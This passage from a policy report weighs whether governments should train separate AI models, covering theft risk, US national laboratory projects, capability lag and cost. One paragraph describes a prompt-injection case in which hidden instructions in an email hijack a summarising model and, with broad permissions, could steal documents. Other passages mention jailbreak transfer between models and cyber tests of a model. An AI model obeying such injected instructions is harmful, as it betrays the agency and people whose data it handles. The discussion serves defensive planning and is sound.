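| Public model safer (a = 0.05) | 6.4% | 8.5% | 5.9% |
| Public model easier to steal (a = 0.5) | 37.0% | 12.6% | 33.6% |
| Thorough retraining of the related model (its t = 0.3) | 8.8% | 9.8% | 7.0% |
| More carry-over to the separate model (its t = 0.4) | 16.6% | 15.4% | 9.3% |

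With the other starting values unchanged, the two options tie when the public model has about an 8.5% yearly chance of theft. Below that, the separate model makes things worse. For a model adapted from an open-weight base, *a* is effectively 1 because everyone can already have the base. With t at 0.7 and g at 0.03, the adapted model's exposure is 71%.

Nobody knows the real values. For *a*, the absence of a confirmed theft by the end of 2025 suggests a low value, but thefts can go unnoticed. Experts on panels convened by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) worried that security at frontier companies lagged behind the value of their weights, and that many companies still had the habits of start-ups or universities. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers. Fourteen forecasters on the Metaculus question *Will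 it be confirmed before 2027* gave a 7% chance that someone would confirm a theft of OpenAI weights in a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face. Because this forecast comes from few people and covers only confirmation in one case, it mostly shows how little evidence is available.

The value of *t* is just as uncertain. Researchers have measured in laboratories how often jailbreaks carry over between models, but carrying over is only one step towards harming a guarded government system. They have also worked mostly with open-weight models that anyone can examine, and a frontier government model might behave differently. Of the three inputs, a government could best estimate *t* itself, by having its own testers study a public model and then attack its private one. It can influence *g* through its own security, but governments have a mixed record of protecting secrets.

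The formula also counts the theft of the government's own weights as no worse than a useful theft of the public ones, though a model trained on secret records could reveal the contents of those records too. Counting such a theft more heavily would favour arrangements with a low *g*. The assumption that the thefts are independent matters less. Even if one intelligence service tends to succeed at both or fail at both, the related model's exposure in the example would still lie between 14% and 16.6%, and the separate model's between 8% and 9.8%.

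### Limiting what a compromised model can reach

A government may be able to get much of the benefit of separation more cheaply by helping companies guard the public model. In the example, halving *a* from 20% to 10% would reduce the related model's exposure to 9.8%, the same as the separate model's original exposure. Better security would also protect every other customer. The priorities that Gekker and colleagues gathered from experts include tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights and chips that keep weights protected while a model is running.

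The other way is to assume that somebody will eventually fool the model, and to limit the damage by restricting its permissions. Suppose an analyst uses a model to summarise incoming email, and one message contains hidden instructions from an attacker. If the model can only read that mailbox and write a draft, the attacker can spoil the summary. If the same model can also search the whole archive, send messages and run programs, the attacker may be able to steal documents.

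The experts ranked detailed permissions for AI agents third among AI security priorities, though one of the paper's authors co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents. Ordinary computer security offers other protections. An agency can divide its network so that an intruder in one part can't move to the next, keep a backup system, and require a person to approve any irreversible action.

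Limits on each agent are not enough if many agents use the same model. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that a financial firm whose agents share a model should assume they will fail together, and set one limit for each agent and another for all of them combined. A ministry could do the same, for example by also capping how much data all its agents combined can send out in an hour, so that many small failures don't add up to a large one.

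In the worked example, such limits would need to cut the harm from each successful theft by about 41% for the shared model to match an unrestricted separate one. A government could put the same limits on a separate model and keep its proportional advantage, but that advantage would prevent less harm, because each successful theft would do less damage. Every permission an agency removes also makes the model less useful.

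Permissions that restrict a model's access to other systems won't correct mistakes in its answers, such as overlooking malicious code or leaving a warning out of an intelligence summary. An agency could have a second model check the first for these mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites evidence that models judge answers from models like themselves more favourably, so the checker should come from a different lineage. It need not be the most capable model available.

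## What the US national laboratories have trained so far

The Energy Department's national laboratories are better placed than any other US government body to train a model from scratch. They run some of the world's fastest supercomputers, employ scientists who are used to very large calculations, and hold data that companies cannot collect from the web. They have trained language models for several years, but the ones they pretrained themselves are small and meant for open research. For larger models, they have started from ones that companies made.

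### AuroraGPT

Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, set the most ambitious target. In November 2023, SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Argonne, the chip maker Intel and several partners wanted to train scientific models with more than a trillion parameters. (Parameters are essentially a model's weights, and their number is a rough measure of its size.) They planned to use Aurora, Argonne's new supercomputer, which has more than 10,000 servers, or nodes. Intel had already run a trillion-parameter model on only 64 of them, but running a model takes far less computation than training it.

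The project, called AuroraGPT, formally began in March 2024, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Project Overview*. That month Ian Foster, one of the project's leaders, proposed a series of models in *AuroraGPT* (2024), with 7 billion, 70 billion, 200 billion and a trillion parameters. Text models would come first, and models that also handle images, graphs and other scientific data would follow by 2026. He illustrated the need with a program that collects research abstracts about a peptide (a short chain of amino acids) and asks ChatGPT which organism it acts on. He wanted a model that already knew a great deal about peptides and that scientists could query millions of times.

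Argonne funded the work as an internal project with Laboratory Directed Research and Development money, the part of a laboratory's budget that it may spend on its own ideas (Thakur, 2025, *AuroraGPT*). The plans also became a little smaller. ALCF's *AuroraGPT*, a case study from the Argonne centre that runs Aurora, gives intended sizes from 8 billion to 400 billion parameters "or more".

Much of the early work went into data. The team gathered general web text, including Dolma, a public collection of about two trillion tokens, and aimed to add around 100 million scientific papers. Most papers are PDF files, which are hard to turn into clean text when they contain formulas and figures. Argonne's researchers wrote a tool that estimates how complicated each file is and picks a fast or a careful converter for it. They wrote another to remove duplicates, because several collections contain the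 same papers and a model is more likely to memorise repeated text. For scientific databases, they had a language model write a description of each record, because filling in a template would have produced thousands of nearly identical passages.

The team then pretrained a 7-billion-parameter model on two trillion tokens. It borrowed the design of Meta's Llama 3, changing the size of some layers to suit Aurora's chips, but trained the weights from scratch on public data. That makes AuroraGPT a government-built model. However, Thakur listed UltraFeedback, a public collection that contains answers and ratings from GPT-4, among the material for the team's fine-tuning experiments. If the finished chat versions were also trained on it, they learned partly from a commercial model's output.

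The largest obstacles were practical. Foreman (2025), co-leader of the training team, explained in the December 2025 talk *AuroraGPT* that the chips and their software were new and that standard training programs did not fully support them. As runs grew, networks and file systems failed in unexpected ways, partly because other scientists were using the same machine. Preparing two trillion tokens for a run took an hour, which slowed debugging until the team rewrote the software and cut the time to two minutes.

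The 7-billion-parameter run used 64 nodes, or about 0.6% of Aurora. The team later trained a 2-billion-parameter model on seven trillion tokens, using 256 nodes in one run and 520 in another. Those were the newest training results Foreman reported. Argonne has not announced an AuroraGPT model with 70 billion parameters or more, so the project did not get past the first step of Foster's plan in model size.

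AuroraGPT did better by its own stated aims. Thakur's list of intended outcomes is mostly data pipelines, training software, ways to test existing models, and research-grade models for other scientists to adapt. ALCF called AuroraGPT a "pilot project" to improve methods, and Argonne produced several of the items on the list. The project also aimed to find out whether scientific papers and data make a model better at science than web text alone does. That outcome matters most to a government deciding whether to build a model, but neither Thakur nor Foreman reported an answer.

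By September 2025 Argonne was running about 30 models on its own computers for its staff, and only four were versions of AuroraGPT. Most of the others came from companies such as OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Google. They included a Llama model with 405 billion parameters, 58 times as many as AuroraGPT's largest. The service had handled 8.7 million requests, but Thakur did not break them down by model.

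On 28 February 2025, about 1,500 scientists at nine laboratories also tested closed reasoning models from OpenAI and Anthropic on more than 2,800 problems from their own research. A Brookhaven researcher credited OpenAI's o3-mini-high with deriving an equation that nobody had solved before, "despite quite a few errors" along the way. One stated goal was to help the companies improve their models, which would in turn help the laboratories. At the time, Argonne was also trying to build its own model.

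### Models for a single science

The laboratories have had more success with narrower models. In the same talk, Foreman described AERIS, an Argonne weather model trained on global weather records from 1979 to 2018, with versions ranging from 1 billion to 80 billion parameters. Foreman reported that its medium-range forecasts beat those of the IFS ensemble, the European weather centre's main forecasting system, and were competitive with those of GenCast, Google DeepMind's weather model. AERIS makes forecasts 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than programs that simulate atmospheric physics. The AERIS team demonstrated its training method on 10,080 of Aurora's 10,624 nodes.

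These are the developers' own results, but they are what one would expect if a government's advantage lies in its data and scientific knowledge. A weather model needs no general text, and meteorologists can check it against decades of forecasts. *Comparative Study of Large Language Model Architectures on Frontier (2024)* introduced an earlier example, MatGPT, a set of published language models for materials science that were pretrained on Frontier, the supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

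Aurora's hardware alone does not explain why AuroraGPT stayed small. In *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models (2026)*, Intel researchers described using Aurora to pretrain models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on four trillion tokens. They also tried a design with 220 billion parameters, which trained about 29 times faster on 32 times as many processors, close to ideal scaling. However, the larger models trained on no more than 100 billion tokens, enough to test the machine but far too few to produce a good model. Nobody has publicly used a laboratory supercomputer to fully pretrain a language model of that size.

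### One model for three weapons laboratories

Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore built the prototype they announced in December 2025 by training public models further on their own documents, without putting the documents in one place. Max Carlson, a Sandia researcher, described the details in a later talk (Carlson (2026), in *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs*).

Carlson argued that the usual alternative, retrieval, has limited value here, because the laboratories cannot easily give one another the documents it needs. A Los Alamos scientist might still benefit from what Sandia's documents contain. The aim was to "share the model without sharing the data", which works only if the model does not recite a Sandia report to a reader at Los Alamos. The method, called federated averaging, works in rounds:

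1. A central server sends each laboratory the same copy of the model.
2. Each laboratory trains its copy on its own documents, using its own supercomputer.
3. Each laboratory sends the changed weights back to the server over an encrypted connection. The documents stay where they are.
4. The server averages the three sets of weights, one number at a time.
5. The server sends out the averaged model, and the next round begins.

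Suppose a particular weight starts at 0.500. After a round of training, it is still 0.500 in Los Alamos's copy but 0.530 in Sandia's and 0.560 in Livermore's. The plain average is 0.530, and all three laboratories continue from there. The standard form of the method gives copies trained on more data more influence on the average. If Livermore had half of the documents and the others a quarter each, the new value would be 0.5375. The laboratories' real collections are unequal, so a plain average would count a small collection as much as a large one, while averaging by size could leave a small laboratory's speciality with little influence on the model.

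The team started with Llama 3 models of 1 billion, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and later added Nemotron 3 Nano, a 30-billion-parameter model from Nvidia. One of its two data sets was about two billion tokens of scientific papers posted on arXiv since January 2024. Llama 3's training data ended in December 2023, so it did not include these papers. Because the papers are public, the team could split them three ways, train a federated model, and compare it with one trained on the whole set in one place. The other data set was real laboratory data, which initially included about 150 million tokens at Sandia. AuroraGPT's 7-billion-parameter model was trained on roughly 13,000 times as much text as the initial Sandia data.

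Carlson gave these training times for two passes through the arXiv papers:

| Model | All the papers at one site | Sandia's third of the papers only | Federated across three laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 20 hours | 7 hours | 11 hours |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 45 hours | 15 hours | 28 hours |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 38 hours | 12 hours | Not finished |

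Federated training across three sites took 55% as long as training at one site for the smallest model and 62% as long for the middle one. A perfect division of the work would have cut the time to a third. Some of the extra time may have been spent waiting in the queues for the laboratories' supercomputers. The runs used modest computing power. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on four chips and the largest on 64, whereas the South Korean consortium behind A.X K1 used up to 1,536 for more than two months.

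The team met several problems that would also affect a bigger project. The server has to hold several copies of the model in memory at once, and a single copy of the 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 130 gigabytes. Nvidia and other suppliers changed their software to use less memory, and Carlson reported that this was no longer a bottleneck. The training software itself kept changing, so the team struggled to keep a working version, and runs on AMD's chips often timed out. (Livermore's machines use AMD chips, while Sandia and Los Alamos also have Nvidia's.)

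Synchronisation is still a problem because the server and the three sites must stay in constant contact, although they exchange data for only a tiny part of the time, and a broken connection can make a long run fail. Carlson wanted software that saves its progress across all the sites and lets them work on separate schedules. He also reported that reinforcement learning, with another language model grading the answers, worked better than plain further training but cost much more. He gave no scores for either method, and none comparing the federated models with those trained at one site, so outsiders can judge only how long federated training takes, not how well it works.

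Sandia has said that the prototype is based on Llama 3 and Nemotron 3 Nano, which anyone can download. The retraining made two passes through a couple of billion tokens, compared with the trillions used in the original pretraining, so the adapted models probably keep many of their base models' weaknesses. The laboratories could use the same method with a secret base model if they had one. Carlson's team is now reusing the method to train models of the equations that describe things like heat and flowing liquids, as part of the Energy Department's newest AI programme.

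### The Genesis Mission

President Trump created that programme, the Genesis Mission, by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order calls for a platform to "train scientific foundation models and create AI agents" (quoted in Lockwood, *The Genesis Mission*). Foundation models are broad models that others adapt to particular tasks. The programme connects all 17 national laboratories and aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within ten years. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, runs it.

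The order left the government free to build a large model of its own, as the Department of Energy had planned under FASST in 2024. Under Genesis, the department has relied on companies for general reasoning. Its April 2026 fact sheet, *Genesis Mission Models Team*, describes the programme's agents as "built atop the best frontier reasoning models from U.S. industry".

*National Initiative for Science, National Security, and Innovation* (2026), a July presentation from the Genesis Mission, sketches how this would work. A scientist types a request, and a set of agents divides up the work of looking up existing knowledge, proposing a hypothesis, designing an experiment, setting up a simulation and analysing the results. The agents use large language models, some in a commercial cloud and some on laboratory computers, along with the department's own data and simulation programs. The government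 contributes the specialised parts and the companies supply the reasoning, much as the Foundation for American Innovation had recommended.

The Department of Energy announced $30 million for the Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon), the main group working on the department's share. Argonne leads the consortium, and its director is Rick Stevens, who led AuroraGPT and once planned a trillion-parameter government model. The department's May presentation, *ModCon* (2026), lists 16 early model teams working on specialised subjects, including fusion, the power grid, nuclear reactors, critical minerals and quantum magnets. Other teams prepare data, write software for agents and test models. No team is assigned to pretrain a large general language model.

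The Genesis Mission has grown quickly, and by October it had funded 297 projects in its first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Its director, Gil, disputed reports that his office was diverting funds from other science to the programme in an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

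Several companies supply models whose weights the laboratories can hold and change. Meta wrote in July that its models were powering some of the first projects. The broadest arrangement is with Reflection AI, a start-up that wants to be the leading American developer of open-weight models. In May 2026, Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* described an agreement in which the company would give the department models to customise with the department's own data. In return, Reflection could use the department's computers for Genesis projects.

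Misha Laskin, Reflection's chief executive, told Axios that scientists need full access to a model to understand and customise it, and that using a closed one was like doing rocket science without being allowed to take the rocket apart. His point is fair for research on the models themselves, but the Brookhaven equation shows that scientists can make discoveries with a closed model too. Laskin also had a commercial interest in the argument, although Reflection had not yet released a frontier open-weight model when the partnership began. It planned to do so later that year. Reflection had separately agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI in classified environments.

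### Genesis-Science-1

Genesis-Science-1, which the Department of Energy and the start-up Arcee AI announced in July 2026, is the closest thing to a flagship language model under Genesis. In August the department presented it as the first product of the Genesis Open Models Initiative, a programme to make open-weight models for scientific research (Department of Energy, 2026). According to Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026), the model will be in the trillion-parameter class, the size Argonne had in mind for AuroraGPT in 2023.

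But this time a company, Arcee AI, is training the model. According to its *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026), Arcee finds the computing power, prepares the data, trains the model and releases it, while the laboratories provide scientific material, suggest realistic tasks and judge the results. Arcee is building the model on the next generation of its own Trinity models. Of the four arrangements, this is a company's open-weight model with government help, and the government does not control the training.

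The most unusual part is that the model will practise in "workbenches", which Arcee plans to fill with the code, tools, logs and failed attempts from real projects. They are meant to recreate the situations described in the Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1*, which explains that scientists rarely start with a tidy question. A researcher may inherit decades-old Fortran code, a simulation that stopped halfway and records that disagree. The model will have to decide what to try next, recover when a tool breaks, and leave a record that another researcher can check. People will approve decisions about safety, security, publication and the use of computing time, and the model will not get blanket access to the department's systems.

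The Department of Energy (2026) set a short schedule for contributing training material. It asked universities, laboratories and companies to apply by 14 August and to deliver material for the early stages of training by 28 August. Examples and tests for the later stages were due on 14 September. Arcee promised to release the weights, a technical report and demonstrations "later this year". By early December neither Arcee nor the department appeared to have released the model or any test results.

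A delay would not be surprising, because Arcee is small for a project of this size. VentureBeat described a team of 30 people that had raised just under $50 million and committed $20 million of it to one training run for an earlier model. The largest Trinity model so far has 400 billion parameters. The Decoder reported that Arcee had cut short the later training of its previous model because it had limited time on a computing cluster. The company wrote that it had secured the computing for Genesis-Science-1 but was also looking for partners who could add more, which is odd because the department sponsoring the model has several of the world's fastest supercomputers.

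Genesis-Science-1 would give a laboratory worried about depending on suppliers the usual advantages of an open-weight model. Arcee also argued that it matters who trained a model, where, and under which country's laws, since many of the best open-weight models come from China.

However, Genesis-Science-1 cannot contain the secret records that the weapons laboratories said commercial models lack. According to Arcee, laboratory material will enter the project only after the department has reviewed it for release. Because the model is open, it also would not suit a government that wants a separate model to guard against theft. AuroraGPT had the same limitation, since one of its working groups was responsible for distributing the results to the public.

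### What is not public about classified work

The department may have other models that it does not discuss. It listed "DOE and NNSA-tuned frontier reasoning models" in its April fact sheet among the things the models team delivers, but did not say whose models these were, who holds the weights, what data they were trained on or where they run. The word "tuned" suggests that somebody has trained companies' models further, or plans to, which would make them adapted models. OpenAI's o3, on Venado, is one commercial model known to be on the weapons laboratories' classified network, but nobody has publicly confirmed any change to its weights.

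Public statements by officials and engineers make it seem unlikely that a laboratory has secretly pretrained a large model. When the three laboratories announced their prototype, Si Hammond of the NNSA said the agency needed a lasting capability to train models. In 2026 Sandia's engineers were still having trouble with federated training of a 70-billion-parameter public model. They would have had less reason to use Llama 3 if a strong government model were available to them. Secret training remains possible because one team at a weapons laboratory may not know what another is doing. Outsiders also cannot see what runs on Livermore's El Capitan, which was built for nuclear weapons work and was the world's fastest supercomputer in June 2025.

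The most plausible next step is for the weapons laboratories to further train an American open-weight model, perhaps Genesis-Science-1, on secret data inside their own facilities. The base model would be much larger than Llama 3, and the laboratories would probably know more about its training than companies normally disclose, but the base model would still be public, as Llama 3 is.

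## How far behind a government model would be, and what it would cost

A laboratory that adapts a public model starts from that model's level of ability, while one that pretrains its own is limited by its computers and staff. Both will probably trail the best commercial models. A model with a one-year capability lag can do roughly what the best model could do a year earlier.

### Estimating the lag from test results

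Nobody has published test scores for a large government-built model. Open-weight models are the nearest substitute, because most of their makers also have fewer chips than the leading American companies. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored 126 on it in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. The best score rose by about 6 points a year before OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024, and has risen by about 14 points a year since.

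In mid-July 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3, scored 157.3 and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5. At 14 points a year, that 5.2-point gap is a little over four months. Release dates give a similar figure, since closed models first passed Kimi K3's score a little over four months earlier, on 5 March, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro. But the error ranges of the two scores overlap slightly, so the gap could be anywhere from nothing to 11 points, which is about nine months.

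In May, Epoch AI had also found an average lag of four months since January, but with a wider gap of 8 points. If scores rise 14 points a year, 8 points would be almost seven months of progress. This estimate is accurate only to within a few months, because companies improve their models in jumps rather than at a steady rate.

A single release can change how far behind a government model would be. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Comparing this with Kimi K3's July score would overstate the lag, at 14 months, because Moonshot released the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gave the new model a score of 55 on a different scale. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) noted that this put it ahead of GPT-6 Astra, at 53, and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58. Six weeks later,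 EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. An agency that began adapting Kimi K3.1 Pro in October would have started close to the frontier and fallen well behind before it finished.

Kimi K3.1 Pro uses the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, for which Moonshot used much more reinforcement learning (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). An agency with enough chips and skilled staff might likewise improve an existing model a lot without paying for pretraining again.

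A government would probably do worse than these figures suggest. Developers can tune models to public tests, which can make the gap look smaller. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, used 17 tests and found open models 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones but 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. Also, the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and an American weapons laboratory would be unlikely to build on one. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, an American alternative from June 2026, scored 143 on Epoch's index. Closed models had passed that score by March 2025, so it was about 14 months behind when it came out.

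The models that the US weapons laboratories are known to use have fallen further behind. The largest base model in their joint prototype, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, scored 125.5, slightly below the original GPT-4 of March 2023. Unless further training greatly improved its general ability, the prototype was more than three and a half years behind in December 2026. OpenAI's o3, which Los Alamos installed on Venado, had the highest score, 147, in April 2025. If Venado still runs o3, its users are almost 20 months behind.

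The index also includes Falcon-180B, from the state-backed Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. It scored 112 in September 2023, about level with OpenAI's cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo and 14 points below GPT-4, which was then six months old. We can't predict what the United States would achieve from one old model built in another country, but the result suggests that public money alone is not enough to match the leading developers.

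### What an overall score hides

An overall score can make two models look closer than they are on the hardest tasks. In July 2026 the British AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3's hacking skills. Their results are in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

ExploitBench tests models on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model must turn each flaw into a working attack, with partial credit for steps along the way. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target computer. The strongest closed models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none. With partial credit, Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of the previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, at 24%.

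The other test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven out of ten.

A model about four months behind on a general index did not manage the most serious kind of attack. The comparison has limits. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would not get the same performance. They called the assessment preliminary and ran only a few tests on Kimi K3. The simulated network had no defenders, and its designers had deliberately left a route open.

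Other measurements give a longer lag for hacking than for general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for cyber work in October, six to seven months behind the best closed models. In the summer, AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from an earlier estimate of six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

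### Estimating the lag from computing power

A government that pretrains its own model can't rely on the work of open-weight developers, so its computers matter more. Suppose the leading company has *k* times as much computing power as the government, and that the leader's computing power grows *g*-fold each year. *L* years ago the leader had less than it has now by a factor of g^L. It therefore had the government's present amount when g^L = k, which gives a lag in years of:

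L = ln k / ln g

The largest machine the Energy Department has announced for AI is Solstice, planned for Argonne, with 100,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceXAI has about 550,000 at its Colossus 2 site, or 5.5 times as many (*k* = 5.5). The largest training runs grew roughly fourfold a year in the early 2020s. At that rate (*g* = 4), the lag is ln 5.5 / ln 4, or about 1.2 years.

Growth may have slowed since then. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with sixfold in 2023. This counts chips for every purpose, not just training, but it is a reasonable lower figure for *g*. If *g* is 2.5, the lag rises to 1.9 years, because the leader needed more time to grow from the government's size to its present one. However, each month of lag represents a smaller difference in ability when growth is slower.

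The same calculation for other machines gives these results, always against 550,000 chips:

| Energy Department machine | AI chips | Main purpose | Lag if computing grows 4-fold a year | Lag if it grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solstice, Argonne (planned) | 100,000 | Genesis Mission | 1.2 years | 1.9 years |
| Aurora, Argonne | 63,744 | Open science | 1.6 years | 2.4 years |
| El Capitan, Livermore | 44,544 | Nuclear weapons work | 1.8 years | 2.7 years |
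| Equinox, Argonne, or Lux, Oak Ridge | About 10,000 each | Genesis Mission | 2.9 years | 4.4 years |

The calculation assumes, not quite correctly, that every chip is equally fast, that the government's methods and staff are as good as the company's, and that both sides use the same share of their chips for training. The chips in Aurora and El Capitan are older than those in the newest company data centres and each does less AI arithmetic, so the real lags for those machines would be longer. Companies also use many of their chips to serve customers and run experiments, which reduces their advantage somewhat.

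These machines are also needed for other work. Aurora runs climate simulations, materials research and much else for scientists across the country. INCITE, a yearly competition for scientific computing time, awards up to 60% of the time on the department's largest open-science computers, and other programmes share most of the rest. El Capitan's purpose is to simulate nuclear weapons, which the United States no longer tests, and training a model there would take time from that work. If *g* is 4, halving the computing power available for training adds half a year to the lag. A project with a tenth of Aurora would then lag by about 3.2 years, compared with 1.6 for the whole machine. AuroraGPT's 7-billion-parameter run used less than a hundredth of Aurora.

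Solstice might offer a larger share, because the department is building it for AI. But ALCF's *Genesis Mission* describes both Solstice and Equinox as being in early development through partnerships with Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle. Such partnerships can reduce what the department pays for a machine, but a company that shares the cost will normally want something in return, such as time on it. Meanwhile, the companies will keep building. If SpaceXAI reached its planned million chips by the time Solstice opened, the lag would be 1.7 to 2.5 years.

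### Why the two estimates differ

The formula overestimates how far China is behind. According to Bogaart and colleagues, about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. With *k* at 7.2, the formula puts Chinese models 1.4 to 2.2 years behind, but the best ones are several months behind. National totals are only a rough guide to how much computing power one company can use, but that alone can't explain such a large error.

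SpaceXAI had one of the largest single computing sites in the world, yet its Grok 4.6 scored 156 on Epoch AI's index in August, slightly below Kimi K3. A developer evidently needs more than a large number of chips to lead, and a chip shortage doesn't keep a good team years behind.

Better methods probably explain much of this. If researchers' improvements triple what each chip achieves every year and everyone learns of them at once, a government with 100,000 chips would be using better methods than the leader did when it had that many. The combined growth rate would be 4 × 3 = 12 times a year, and the lag would fall to 1.70 / 2.48 years, or about eight months, which is close to the open-weight developers' lag.

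A government project would benefit fully from shared methods only if it learned them as quickly as the companies do. Published research and hired staff would help, but companies no longer publish many of their best methods. If secret techniques made the leader's training three times as efficient as the government's, *k* would rise from 5.5 to 16.5 and the lag, without adjusting for shared methods, would rise to two years.

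The other shortcut is distillation. If the American security agencies are right that Chinese companies have used it on the leading American models, it accounts for part of the small lag. A government could do the same legally by paying for those models' outputs, but that would bring back some of the shared weaknesses a separate model is meant to avoid. A project that values separation should therefore expect a longer lag than the open-weight developers have. One to two years seems plausible for a well-funded project with a machine like Solstice. A project with the resources the laboratories have actually used for language models would be several years behind.

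### The cost of a frontier-scale project

Estimates of the cost of training a leading model range from hundreds of millions of dollars in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* to billions in the paper by Woodward and Rogoyski. They differ partly because the final training run costs much less than everything else needed to build the model, including computers, failed experiments and staff.

The European gigafactories are a rough guide to the cost of the computers. An earlier version of the plan called for about 100,000 chips at each site, and a site will cost at least €4–5 billion, or about $5 billion. If the equipment lasts four years, that is $1.25 billion a year. A site of this size draws perhaps 150 megawatts, within the range Woodward and Rogoyski give for a frontier cluster. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would cost about $92 million a year, a small amount compared with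 the equipment.

Staff would cost more than electricity. The Federation of American Scientists found that senior researchers at AI companies earn at least five times the cap on most government salaries, or about $1 million a year. A team of 200 at that rate would cost $200 million a year. Contractors run most of the national laboratories, so the laboratories have more freedom over pay than an ordinary agency. But physicists might leave if AI researchers at the same laboratory earned five times as much.

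The total is about $1.5 billion a year, not counting the extra chips needed to run the finished model. That is well under 1% of American defence spending, and the United States could easily afford it for a year or two. But the machine in this example is the size of Solstice, so it would produce a model more than a year behind.

Keeping that distance would cost more every year. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of the leading edge multiplies by two to three and a half each year. If spending starts at $1.5 billion and doubles each year, it reaches $12 billion in the fourth year and totals $22.5 billion over the four years. If it multiplies by three and a half, the total is about $89 billion. The bill to fund FASST would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for all of the department's AI work, enough for the first year of this example but not the second.

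With a fixed budget, the lag would keep growing. If better chips let the same money buy 1.4 times as much computing power each year, while the leader's computing power grows fourfold, the lag increases by 1 − ln 1.4 / ln 4, or about 0.76 years, every year. A model that started 15 months behind would be more than three years behind after three years. Governments usually set a project's budget and then hold it roughly level, which works much better for building a telescope than for keeping a model near the frontier.

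### How much of the Genesis money is new

The department announced about $320 million for AI and science in December 2025 and $293 million in March 2026, as part of the Genesis Mission. Together these are about two-fifths of one year's cost in this example. The department divided the money among hundreds of teams working on fusion, materials, biology and other subjects. ModCon, the consortium closest to developing general models, got $30 million, or about 5% of the total.

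Much of this money was not new. The December package included $79 million for SciDAC, a scientific computing programme that began in 2001, and $16 million for DIII-D, a fusion experiment in San Diego that has run since the 1980s. The executive order that created Genesis directed the energy secretary to identify computers the government already had, and provided no funding. The programme's director denied to Zhang that it takes money from other research, but whether it does depends partly on what the department would have given those teams without the Genesis label. Either way, the funding includes nothing close to the cost of pretraining a frontier model.

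This probably explains the department's choice of partners. Arcee AI, which is training Genesis-Science-1 for it, spent $20 million on a training run for an earlier model, about 1% of the yearly cost above. A department with a few hundred million dollars to spread over all of its science can support projects of Arcee's size, but it can't compete with a company that spends billions.

### Spreading the cost over users

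A company pays to train a model once and can then sell it to as many customers as it has the chips to serve. If it had 50 million paying customers, a yearly cost of $1.5 billion would be $30 per customer. If the Pentagon trained such a model and all 1.7 million people who have used GenAI.mil used it, the cost would be nearly $900 per person. If the model held classified information and only 50,000 people could use it, the cost would be $30,000 per person.

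The same $1.5 billion would buy about 94 trillion tokens from Claude Fable 5.2, assuming three input tokens for every output token. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the model's price as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. That is about 55 million tokens a year for each GenAI.mil user, or roughly 80,000 pages. A copy on a classified network would cost more, and the government would have to pay to guard it, but commercial access would still cost less than a government-built model.

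Companies also learn from their customers. Millions of people try a public model on tasks its makers never thought of, and their complaints show what to fix. A classified model has few users, who may not be allowed to describe their problems to the people who could solve them. A government could sell or give away a civilian version to get more users and spread the cost, but the public would then have access to a model related to the secret one.

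Defence ministries buy some expensive equipment for few users, such as submarines, and don't judge it by cost per user. A separate model might be worth $30,000 per user if it prevented one serious compromise of secret systems. Cost per user is a better argument against using a government-built model for email and paperwork, which make up much of what a large office wants from AI, than against using one for a few sensitive tasks.

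### When a lag matters

Lag matters most when an opponent has a better model. A translator only needs a model that translates well, even if a better one exists elsewhere. In cyber security, how good a government's model has to be depends on how good its opponent's model is.

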